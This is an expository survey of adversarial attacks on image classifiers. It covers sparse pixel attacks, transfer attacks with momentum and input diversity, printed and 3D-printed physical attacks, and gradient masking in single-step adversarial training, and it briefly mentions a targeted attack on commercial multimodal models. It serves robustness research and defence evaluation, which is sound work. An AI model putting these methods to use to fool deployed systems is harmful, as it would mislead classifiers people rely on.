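Some evidence suggests that one-step sparse attacks choose poor locations in real networks too. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compares one step of a modern sparse attack with a much stronger set of attacks to explain why training on the one-step examples fails. The two methods changed substantially different pixels, and the paper concludes that the locations contributed more to the failure than the sizes of the changes. This evidence is indirect, since two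 strong attacks might also choose different pixels.

### Removing pixels instead of adding them

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs. Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack that works in the opposite direction:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Using only the allowed pixels, search for a change δ that reaches the target class and has a small L2 size.
3. Compute the gradient g of the attack's objective at the altered image. For each allowed pixel i, use gᵢδᵢ to estimate how much its change contributes.
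4. Restore the pixel that contributes least to its original value, and bar it from changing again.
5. Return to line 2. When the search in line 2 fails, keep the last successful image.

The search in line 2 uses gradient descent to minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's logit, or zero if it does not. The attack begins with a very small c and doubles it until the search succeeds. Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves much computation.

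When Carlini and Wagner left the gradient out of line 3 and removed the pixel with the smallest change, regardless of its effect, the final L0 was 1.5 times as high.

The table gives the average number of changes in successful attacks. JSMA-Z uses logits and JSMA-F uses probabilities.

| Dataset and target | Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | JSMA-Z | JSMA-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest class | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
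| MNIST, random class | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest class | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest class | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random class | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest class | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Every attack in the table always succeeded, except JSMA-Z, which failed on 2% of the hardest MNIST targets. JSMA does not find the sparsest change. For a random target, JSMA-Z changed at least 3.5 times as many pixels as necessary on MNIST and more than four times as many on CIFAR-10. The table does not show whether the CIFAR-10 rows count pixels or colour values, so they are unreliable for comparison with other papers.

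The gap comes partly from how the two attacks change pixels, as well as from whether they add pixels to the set being changed or remove them from it. JSMA as published changes every chosen pixel in the same direction and, with its usual settings, by the maximum amount. The L0 attack can brighten some pixels and darken others, by any amount. It takes 2 to 10 times as long to run as an optimised version of JSMA.

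On ImageNet, where JSMA's pair search could not run, the L0 attack succeeded on every image. On average, it needed to change 48 of the 89,401 pixels (about 0.05%) for an untargeted attack, 410 for a random target class and 5,200 for the least likely class. This difference is another reason to check the target before comparing sparsity figures.

The L0 attack is also greedy, because it never lets a pixel change again after barring it. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set of pixels as minimal but possibly not minimum, because a completely different set might be smaller. A digit image has about 10³³ possible sets of 16 pixels, far too many to try.

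### Sparse attacks after JSMA

*FocusBranch* (2026), which presents a tool for checking whether changing a few pixels could fool a network, describes two common approaches to sparse attacks. Some attacks search directly over sets of pixels, while others replace the pixel count with a smoother measure so that they can use gradient descent.

SparseFool, from 2018, replaces L0 with L1, the sum of the absolute changes. It first uses DeepFool, an L2 attack, to find a nearby point on the boundary between two classes. It treats the boundary there as flat, then changes the most influential pixel value until the image reaches the flat boundary or the value reaches the end of its range. If the value reaches the end of its range first, SparseFool moves on to the next most influential value. If the network still gives the original label afterwards, the procedure starts again from the new image.

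Sparse attacks must keep pixel values within the valid range. Modas and colleagues first tried a simpler L1 version of DeepFool that ignored this limit. It fooled an ImageNet network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but some of the new values fell outside the range. Clipping those values to the range reduced the success rate to 13%.

"SparseFool: A Few Pixels Make a Big Difference" compares SparseFool with JSMA and with the one-pixel attack, which uses an evolutionary algorithm and, despite its name, can change more than one pixel. The table gives the median percentage of pixels each attack changed.

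| Dataset and network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66% | 4.85% | 9.43% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27% | 3.91% | 0.20% |

SparseFool changed fewer pixels than JSMA in every comparison and was 5 to 18 times faster. The comparison is slightly unfair to JSMA, which was given a random target class even though any wrong label counted as a success. On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack needed only one or two pixels, compared with about 11 to 13 for SparseFool. But the one-pixel attack took over 100 seconds per image, and Modas and colleagues tested it on only 100 images.

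SparseFool also shows that sparse changes to photographs need not be extreme. In a test on 100 ImageNet images, Modas and colleagues limited how far each pixel value could move, and the number of changed pixels stayed almost constant for limits of about 25 or more on the 0 to 255 scale.

Sparse-RS, from 2020, is a black-box attack that needs only the network's output scores, not its gradients. It starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random. At each step, it swaps some of these pixels for others, again with random extreme colours, and keeps the new version only if the correct class's lead shrinks. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

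With 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, Sparse-RS raised the error rates of two ImageNet networks to 98.2% and 95.8%. A variant of JSMA that uses the gradient of the loss reached only 42.6% and 39.6%, and these figures include images the networks misclassify without any attack. When Croce and colleagues replaced the exact gradients with rough estimates, the JSMA variant's error rates rose to 49.6% and 44.8%. Since the rough estimates worked better, the pixels with the largest gradients are evidently often not the best ones to change.

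When Sparse-RS could change 150 pixels, it fooled one of the networks on every image, and half the images took 25 queries or fewer. Random guessing could not have worked in so few queries if harmful sets of pixels were rare.

Sparse-PGD, from 2024, splits the change to an image into the amount each pixel would change and a mask of zeros and ones that selects which pixels to change. It updates the amounts with sign steps, as I-FGSM does. To set the mask, it keeps a score for each pixel, adjusts the scores with gradient steps, and selects the k pixels with the highest scores. If the selection stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new scores at random. The mask makes the attack sparse even though it uses sign steps.

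Zhong and Liu ran several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 20 pixels. The table gives robust accuracy. PGD₀ is an earlier attack that takes a gradient step and then cuts the change back to the pixel limit.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on L∞ examples | Training on Sparse-PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| SparseFool | 17.5% | 49.4% | 88.3% |
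| PGD₀ | 0.4% | 26.9% | 86.1% |
| Sparse-PGD (better of two versions) | 0.0% | 9.9% | 81.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0% | 6.7% | 61.8% |

The table understates the effectiveness of SparseFool, which has no fixed pixel limit of its own and loses much of its strength when restricted to 20 pixels. The last column matters most for testing defences, because gradient attacks alone would make the network seem about 20 percentage points more robust than it is. Zhong and Liu therefore recommend running Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS together.

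σ-zero, also from 2024, looks for the smallest number of changed values. L0 has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes at all. σ-zero instead counts each change δᵢ as

δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 of a full change, while a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Gradient descent can reduce this smooth count but tends to leave many tiny changes, so the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. It raises the threshold while the image fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

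Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD, giving each attack about the same number of passes through the network. The table shows the attacks' success rates under a limit on how many colour values each could change.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L∞ training, 24 values | CIFAR-10, L1 training, 24 values | ImageNet, ordinary training, 100 values | ImageNet, L∞ training, 100 values |
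|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 30.9% | 89.3% | 45.9% |
| Sparse-PGD (better of two versions) | 66.4% | 36.2% | 95.4% | 66.3% |
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 38.7% | 99.7% | 78.8% |

Sparse-RS does worse here, with 2,000 queries per image, than in the earlier experiments, where it had at least 10,000. Random search seems to need more attempts on harder networks, and gradients help most when the attacker has little time.

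On the ordinary ImageNet network, σ-zero needed to change a median of five colour values, which can fit in two pixels. Carlini and Wagner's average of 48 came from a different network, and a few difficult images can raise an average, so better attacks probably explain only part of the difference.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) introduces the most recent of these attacks. The paper describes every attack it studies as repeatedly proposing a new set of pixels and values, then deciding whether to keep it. JSMA uses the gradient to make proposals and accepts all of them, while Sparse-RS makes random proposals and accepts only improvements. The new attack uses the gradient to make proposals and checks them against the true loss.

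A simplified model in the paper helps explain why this combination works. In it, some pixels help the attacker, and the attack succeeds once it has included enough of them. If 20 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, a randomly chosen pixel has about a 2% chance of helping. A gradient that ranks pixels poorly can still improve on those odds, provided the attack discards the pixels that don't help.

### What people and detectors notice

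Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read digits that JSMA had altered. They recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. The study had three parts:

| Part | Participants | Images | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 74 | 222 | 95.3% |
| Different numbers of changed pixels | 184 | 1,707 | 90% below 14.29% of pixels, 71% above |
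| Different sizes of change per pixel | 203 | 5,355 | 95% overall, about 90% for the largest changes |

The 90% and 71% figures come from 184 of the 349 people. The 14.29% threshold is 112 pixels, well above JSMA's average of 32. Even below the threshold, people made errors about twice as often as on unaltered digits. The group above the threshold includes images with anywhere from 14.29% to 100% of their pixels changed, so the 71% is weak evidence about images just past the threshold.

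Papernot and colleagues' study shows that JSMA usually preserves the meaning of the image. They also concluded that people cannot perceive the changes, but the study did not test this, and someone can easily read a 3 with white specks on it and still see the specks. On the hardest targets in Carlini and Wagner's tests, JSMA-Z changed 180 pixels, or 23% of the image, so it may not preserve the meaning there.

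Software can detect the specks too. Papernot and colleagues found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in their adversarial digits than in ordinary ones. They warned that this might not hold for other kinds of image. *USAD* (2026) tests statistical detectors on Sparse-PGD examples with 10, 20, 50 and 100 changed pixels. In nearly every test, two of the detectors had a detection power of 1.000, meaning they always caught the attack. However, Sparse-PGD is not designed to avoid detection, and an attack built to fool both the classifier and the detector might do better.

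### Is a pixel count a realistic limit?

Supporters of L0 point to attackers who can change only part of an input. Zhong and Liu cite broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on a road sign. Modas and colleagues suggest that sunlight reflecting off raindrops on a stop sign might have the same effect by accident. In each case, a small area can change a lot while the rest stays the same, which an L∞ limit of 8/255 rules out.

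The case is stronger for malware detection. Papernot and colleagues argue that programs are harder to alter than images, so an attacker benefits from changing fewer features. Many malware detectors use features that are either present or absent. Any change to such a feature has size 1, so L∞ is the same whether one feature changes or a hundred, and L2 is the square root of L0. The number of changed features is then the natural measure, although it does not account for some features being much easier to change than others without breaking the program.

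The main objection to L0 for physical attacks is that it ignores where the changed pixels are. A sticker covers one connected area, while JSMA and most later sparse attacks can change pixels anywhere in the image, which makes the attack much easier. In experiments by Croce and colleagues, changing 50 scattered pixels was enough to raise an ImageNet network's error rate to 98.2%. A 20 by 20 pixel patch, which covers eight times the area, fooled the same network on 87.8% of images with the same number of queries. Tests with scattered pixels may therefore greatly overestimate the danger from a sticker of the same size.

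One remedy is to count areas instead of pixels. Zhong and Liu use a group L0 norm, which is the smallest number of patches, rows or other chosen shapes needed to cover every changed pixel. Five separate patches of 3 by 3 pixels have an ordinary L0 of 45 but a group L0 of 5. This norm describes sticker attacks much better, but the evaluator has to decide the shape and size of the attacker's marks in advance.

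## Transfer to other models and survival in photographs

An attacker without access to a model's weights can make adversarial examples on a different model, the source model, and hope that they also fool the target. An example that fools both models is said to transfer. Early experiments on ImageNet suggested that I-FGSM, the stronger attack when the attacker has the weights, transfers worse than FGSM. This is mostly true of the plain versions of the two attacks, though the size of the difference depends on how one measures transfer. Later versions of I-FGSM transfer better than FGSM.

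### Two ways to count

Kurakin and colleagues measure transfer on images that the source model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these that a second model also misclassifies. It fits the case of an attacker who tries each example on the source model first and uses only those that work. The plain error rate is the share of all the altered images that the second model gets wrong, including images on which the attack failed against the source model and images it would have misclassified without the attack.

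They altered 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16/255 and compared four networks. Models A and B were Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of their training images. Model C was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and model D was an Inception v4. The table gives the results on model B for examples made on model A.

| Measure on model B | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterative least-likely-class |
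|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate, top-1 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Error rate, top-1 | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Transfer rate, top-5 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Error rate, top-5 | 28% | 17% | 12% |

In one combination of source and second model, FGSM led I-FGSM by 10 points in top-1 transfer rate but by only one point in top-1 error rate. Across all 12 combinations, its lead was 10 to 21 points in transfer rate and 1 to 10 points in error rate.

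The measures disagree because they divide by different numbers of images. Model A misclassified 65% of the images under FGSM and 78% under I-FGSM. A network of this kind gets about 22% of unaltered images wrong. If those stay wrong under attack, FGSM caused new errors on about 43% of the images and I-FGSM on about 56%. Multiplying by the transfer rates gives 24% of all images for FGSM and 26% for I-FGSM, so I-FGSM seems to have produced slightly more examples that fooled both models. Its transfer rate is lower because it also fooled model A on images where a single step failed, and model B is presumably harder to fool on those images too.

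After the same calculation, FGSM still transferred better in the top-5 results, producing transferable examples for about 20% of the images, compared with about 10% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM usually pushed the true class out of the top five on model A, but on model B the true class more often lost only first place. The iterative least-likely-class method transferred badly by every measure, and its top-1 error rate of 32% is only about 10 points above the rate for unaltered images.

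Later experiments confirm that FGSM's advantage does not come only from how errors are counted. Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, and counted the errors over all of them. FGSM beat I-FGSM on 10 of the 12 combinations of ordinarily trained networks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with 5,000 images in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) and found FGSM ahead on all 12, by margins ranging from under 2 points to nearly 14.

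### Does I-FGSM overfit the source model?

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that iterative attacks may overfit the source model. Dong and colleagues developed the idea. Networks that learn the same task have similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small regions of high loss that the others lack. FGSM's single step is too coarse to find these regions, while I-FGSM can move into one and stay there. On this view, making an adversarial example is like training a model, with the source network as the training data and transfer as accuracy on new data.

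When Dong and colleagues increased the number of I-FGSM steps on an Inception v3 from 1 to 10, the attack's success on three other networks gradually fell. However, their algorithm divides the budget equally among the steps, so any pixel value that changes direction ends short of the edge of its range, whereas FGSM moves nearly every value by the full ε. More steps can therefore produce a smaller change in L2, and larger changes transfer better. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of examples that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, but the number that transferred grew by more than 20%.

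Attacking several networks at once helps separate the two explanations. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the average, and tested the resulting images on a fourth.

| Held-out network | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% |

I-FGSM beat FGSM on all four networks. The overfitting explanation predicts this, because a pocket that exists in only one network helps little against the average of three. The size of the change cannot explain the result, since FGSM already makes nearly the largest L2 change that the budget allows. Size may still account for part of FGSM's advantage when there is only one source model. Using several source models does not always favour repeated steps. With an L2 limit and six source networks, the iterative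 attack beat the one-step attack on three held-out networks and lost on the other four, three of which had adversarial training.

Running an attack for longer does not usually make transfer worse, so repeated steps do not always lead to overfitting. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, extended targeted attacks from 40 steps to 100. Most of them improved, but some did not, and an attacker cannot know beforehand when to stop. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports that going from 10 steps to 50 raised success on undefended networks by an average of 6.9%.

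Extra steps do not help plain I-FGSM examples transfer when the attacker wants a particular class. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) tested examples made on a ResNet-50 against an Inception v3. I-FGSM reached the chosen class in 0.0% to 0.2% of attempts, whether it ran for 10 steps or 400. The success rate of a version that mixes other pictures into the image at each step rose from 1.4% to 5.8%. Similarly, one team described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) found that targeted examples from a single source model lowered the accuracy of other models but almost never produced the chosen class. This helps explain why the least-likely-class method, which uses its whole perturbation budget to move toward one distant class, transfers poorly.

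### Momentum and input diversity

Dong and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting with momentum. Their attack keeps a running total G of past gradients, which starts at zero, and updates it and the image as follows:

G_{N+1} = μ · G_N + g / ‖g‖₁

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · sign(G_{N+1}) }

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the current image. Dividing it by the sum of the absolute values of its entries stops steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Setting μ to 0 gives I-FGSM, and setting it to 1 adds up all the gradients so far. Transfer was best when μ was about 1.

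Suppose the scaled gradient entries for one pixel value over three steps are 3, −1 and −1. I-FGSM moves the value up, down and down. With momentum and μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the value moves up all three times. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made successive changes more alike. They suggest that this steadiness helps the attack escape local maxima of the loss that are specific to one network, but note that it also makes the total change larger in L2, which may itself help transfer. In the test with three source networks, momentum raised success on the held-out network to between 69.6% and 87.9%.

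Xie and colleagues took a different approach, called input diversity. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack randomly enlarges the image from 299 pixels a side to at most 329 and pads it with zeros, at a random position, to 330. It then computes the gradient through this altered copy and uses that gradient to update the original image. Changes that depend on the exact position of every pixel work poorly on such copies, so the attack tends to find changes that still work after resizing and padding.

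The table shows the success rates of adversarial examples made on a ResNet-152 with ε = 15/255. The last column gives the rates against an Inception v3 trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks.

| Attack | ResNet-152 (source) | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.2% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.1% | 20.8% | 5.4% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.0% | 50.1% | 18.2% |
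| I-FGSM with input diversity | 99.2% | 53.8% | 13.0% |
| I-FGSM with both | 99.2% | 78.9% | 35.2% |

Both additions more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on the ordinary Inception v3 without reducing it on the source model. Together they raised the rate on Inception v3 from well below FGSM's to more than twice FGSM's. All the iterative attacks in the table used the same budget, step size and number of steps, so I-FGSM transferred poorly because of the direction of its steps, not their number.

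When Xie and colleagues applied input diversity to attacks with several source models, raising the probability of altering the image increased success on held-out networks but reduced it on the source networks. Using altered copies only a small part of the time brought much of the benefit with little loss of success on the source networks.

### The ranking in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. Its untargeted tests used ε = 16/255, with 10 steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives error rates for examples made on a ResNet-50. The final column, calculated from the paper's results, averages the error rates for the other 12 models and defences. The paper's own average also includes the source model, which overstates how well I-FGSM transfers.

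| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| Momentum and input diversity | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

I-FGSM did worse than FGSM on all 12, so the old ranking of the two plain attacks still holds. The step size was a tenth of the budget, so I-FGSM again could not change direction and still reach the edge of the budget, which probably exaggerates the difference. But the ranking no longer matters much to an attacker, because OPS, another iterative attack, transferred to ViT, a vision transformer, more than seven times as often as FGSM did. OPS computes gradients through many randomly altered versions of the image and the source model.

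*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) measured transfer using nine attacks and 190 image classifiers, but did not include FGSM or plain I-FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggested in 2016 that the poor transfer of iterative examples gives models some indirect protection against black-box attacks. Given these later results, a defender should not rely on that protection.

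Targeted transfer has also improved and now extends beyond classifiers. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a targeted attack on six commercial models that accept images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% with 100 steps to 85.5% with 300, then was 82.5% with 400 and 84.5% with 500, so steps beyond 300 brought no benefit but did little harm. With 100 image pairs per model, differences of about a point mean little.

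There is much less evidence on JSMA. Combey and colleagues tested untargeted versions on traffic signs in a black-box setting and report that their weighted and Taylor versions did better than plain JSMA. Their images and networks are too different from those in the ImageNet experiments to rank JSMA against FGSM or I-FGSM. One reason to expect weak transfer is that JSMA stops as soon as the source model's label changes. The image may then lie just past that model's decision boundary, and a second model with a slightly different boundary could still classify it correctly.

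### Printing and photographing the images

An attacker may also have to fool a classifier that receives its pictures from a camera, not as image files. The attacker's changes then have to survive printing, lighting and the camera. Kurakin and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced I-FGSM. They printed clean and adversarial images side by side on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a handheld phone under ordinary indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. QR codes in the corners of each page were used to straighten and crop the photographs automatically. An Inception v3 model then classified the cropped photographs.

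The destruction rate measures how often a transformation undoes an attack. Among images that the model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when adversarial, it is the share that the model classifies correctly again after the adversarial version is transformed. A high rate is bad for the attacker. The table shows top-1 results for ε = 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images for each attack.

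| | FGSM | I-FGSM | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on adversarial image files | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy on photographs of them | 36.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy on photographs of the clean images | 79.8% | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Destruction rate | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Photographing the images reversed the attacks' order of effectiveness. The least-likely-class method fooled the model on almost every image file but lowered accuracy on the photographs by only 11 points, compared with 24 points for I-FGSM and 43 for FGSM. Unlike in the transfer experiment, FGSM was clearly the most effective by either measure. Each destruction rate comes from only about 50 to 80 images, so it could easily be off by 10 points, but the differences between the attacks are larger than that.

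FGSM's advantage shrank with the budget. At 2/255, the destruction rates were 61.1% for FGSM, 71.7% for I-FGSM and 82.1% for the least-likely-class method.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested an attacker who prints only the most promising images. They kept an image only if the model classified the clean version correctly, left the true class out of its top five for the adversarial version, and gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8. FGSM examples selected this way survived better than random ones, with a destruction rate of 5.1% instead of 12.5%. Examples from the iterative methods unexpectedly survived worse, with the rate rising from 40.4% to 60.0% for I-FGSM and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class method.

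Their explanation is that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photography destroy. If so, high confidence on the image file is a poor predictor of whether an attack will still work in a photograph of the printed image. The choice of images may also have contributed. A single step rarely produces a confident mistake, so the filter for FGSM probably selected pictures that were already easy to misclassify. The model classified only 81.8% of the clean photographs correctly in FGSM's prefiltered set, compared with 93.3% in I-FGSM's and 95.8% in the set for the least-likely-class method.

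"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also tested simpler transformations, applied by computer to 1,000 images, to find which part of printing and photographing destroys adversarial examples. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. FGSM examples were again the most resistant, and no transformation destroyed every example. Blur and JPEG compression both remove fine detail, which fits the explanation that iterative attacks rely on subtle pixel patterns. I-FGSM also does not always change the image by the full amount allowed, and noise may mask a smaller change more easily.

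Photographed examples can also transfer. Kurakin and colleagues showed printed adversarial images to a phone app that used a different classifier, and the app mislabelled some of them. They did not measure how often examples survive both photographing and transfer.

### Putting the camera into the search

None of the three attacks in the photograph experiment took any account of the camera. Kurakin and colleagues therefore described their results as a lower bound on what an attack designed for cameras could achieve. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such an attack, which they call expectation over transformation. It looks for an altered image x′ that maximises the average, over many random transformations t, of

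log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))

The first term rewards a high probability for the chosen wrong class after the transformation. The second penalises a visible difference d between the altered and original pictures, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. At each step, the attack draws new random transformations, computes the gradient through them, and updates x′. For flat images, the transformations were rotation, rescaling, shifting, added noise, and lightening or darkening.

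Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images with a random target class for each, then tested every result under 1,000 new random simulated transformations. On average, the model classified the images as the target class 96.4% of the time and as the correct class 0.9% of the time. They then added models of 3D rendering, camera noise and printing errors to the search and 3D-printed two objects. In 100 photographs of a turtle from many angles, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, another wrong class in 16, and a turtle in 2. The attack was less successful on a baseball with espresso as the target, with 59 photographs labelled espresso and 10 labelled correctly.

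This attack takes many gradient steps towards a chosen class, as the least-likely-class method does, yet its examples survive in photographs. The fragile examples in the earlier experiment came from a search that used only one exact version of each image. Input diversity improves transfer in much the same way, although Xie and colleagues use one random copy per step instead of averaging over several.

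The success rates of the two photograph experiments are not directly comparable, because Athalye and colleagues did not use an L∞ limit of 16/255. They measured the change to the image by its Euclidean size in a colour space designed to match human perception, and controlled it with λ. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change. Some of the improvement over the earlier attacks may therefore come from changing the image more.

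## Why training on single-step examples can give false robustness

Adversarial training makes new adversarial examples from each batch of training images and adjusts the weights to classify them correctly. The weights keep changing, so the attack has to run again for every batch. With FGSM, this takes two gradient computations per image, one for the attack and one for the weights. With 7-step PGD it takes eight. The case for using FGSM is a short argument:

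1. FGSM finds a change that is nearly as harmful as the worst one within the budget.
2. A network trained on FGSM examples learns to classify them correctly.
3. Therefore, the network also resists the worst change.

Training on FGSM examples usually teaches a network to classify them. Early in training, FGSM also often finds roughly the worst change to an image. But we can conclude that the finished network is robust only if this is still true after training, and nothing in the training procedure ensures that.

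The reason is that FGSM takes its direction from the network's own gradient, so training can lower the loss on FGSM examples in two ways. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, write them as

L(x_FGSM) ≈ max L(x + δ) ≈ 0, or L(x_FGSM) ≪ max L(x + δ)

where the maximum covers every change δ within the budget. In the first case, no permitted change does much harm. In the second, harmful changes still exist, but FGSM no longer finds them. The training loss can be equally low in both cases.

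### The ImageNet result of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on ImageNet, replacing half of the images in each batch with one-step least-likely-class examples. They drew the budget for each example at random, up to 16/255. The table shows the network's top-1 accuracy under three attacks.

| Attack | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
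| I-FGSM | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the adversarially trained network kept 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack but 1.5% against the iterative attack with the same target and budget. With ordinary training, the figures were 29.5% and 0.7%. Adversarial training added 44 points against the attack used in training and less than one point against its iterative version. Under I-FGSM, accuracy was slightly lower with adversarial training (23.2%) than with ordinary training (25.9%).

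Kurakin and colleagues acknowledged that training on single-step examples gave no resistance to iterative attacks. They also tried training on iterative examples, but this failed, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Doubling the number of filters in each layer made a network nearly as accurate under single-step attacks as on clean images, but none of their networks came close to that accuracy under iterative attacks.

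### Label leaking

After training on FGSM examples, the network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of the images that FGSM had altered with a budget of 16/255. At least 10.4% of the images must therefore have changed from misclassified to correctly classified under attack, which is 44% of the network's errors on clean images.

FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the change it makes depends on that label. The change is also very regular, because nearly every pixel value moves by exactly ε. Kurakin and colleagues believe that the network learned to recognise these patterns and use them to work out the label, an effect they call label leaking. They say a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the one made without it.

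Replacing the true label with the network's own prediction removes the effect. The attack then depends only on the image and the network, so it cannot add information about the true label that the clean image lacked. The attack differs from FGSM only when the prediction is wrong, where FGSM would encode the correct label in the altered image. Targeting the least likely class works for the same reason. A network trained and tested with that one-step attack had an accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial images with a perturbation size of 16/255.

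I-FGSM uses the true label, so it could in principle leak that label. Kurakin and colleagues found that it did not, presumably because its changes are more varied and harder to predict. Each pixel's final value depends on gradients at many points, which leaves no simple pattern for the model to learn.

Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST because the effect was small there. An earlier network trained on FGSM examples leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

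Label leaking makes FGSM a poor test of a network trained on FGSM examples, but it cannot explain the gap between 73.9% and 1.5%, because the training attack in that experiment never used the true label.

### How training can make the gradient misleading

Tramèr and colleagues examined the same Inception v3 and found gradient masking, meaning that its gradient had become a poor guide to harmful changes that still existed nearby. On 1,000 test images, they compared the one-step least-likely-class attack with an iterative attack. The one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an Inception v3 with ordinary training, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the two attacks' changes fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the changes were almost perpendicular.

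The adversarially trained network's gradient was larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the problem was its direction. The 19% figure also suggests that a single step was a rough approximation on ImageNet even before adversarial training.

When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found sharp curves very close to the original image that did not reflect the wider slope. A made-up example with one pixel value shows how little the loss has to change. Let the value move by at most 1 in either direction, and let the loss be 2 + δ. FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 3. Now suppose training adds a small ripple:

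L(δ) = 2 + δ − 0.2 sin(10δ)

The ripple changes the loss by at most 0.2, but it turns the slope at δ = 0 from 1 to −1. FGSM now moves to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.89, so the training loss has fallen by 70%. The network is no more robust, though, because the worst loss in the range is 3.11, at δ = 1, which is slightly higher than before.

The slope is positive at about 69% of points in the range, so an attacker who first moves away from the original image will usually find the right direction. I-FGSM with small steps would stall beside the ripple in this example, but a real image can be changed in many other directions, and iterative attacks got past the curvature in the ImageNet network.

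### What transfer and a random first step reveal

Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks on the adversarially trained Inception v3 did worse when they used the network's own gradients than when they used examples made on another network. If the network's gradients were useful to an attacker, the opposite should happen. The table gives top-1 error rates under the one-step least-likely-class attack with a budget of 16/256. Both networks misclassify 22.0% of images without any attack.

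| Examples made on | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
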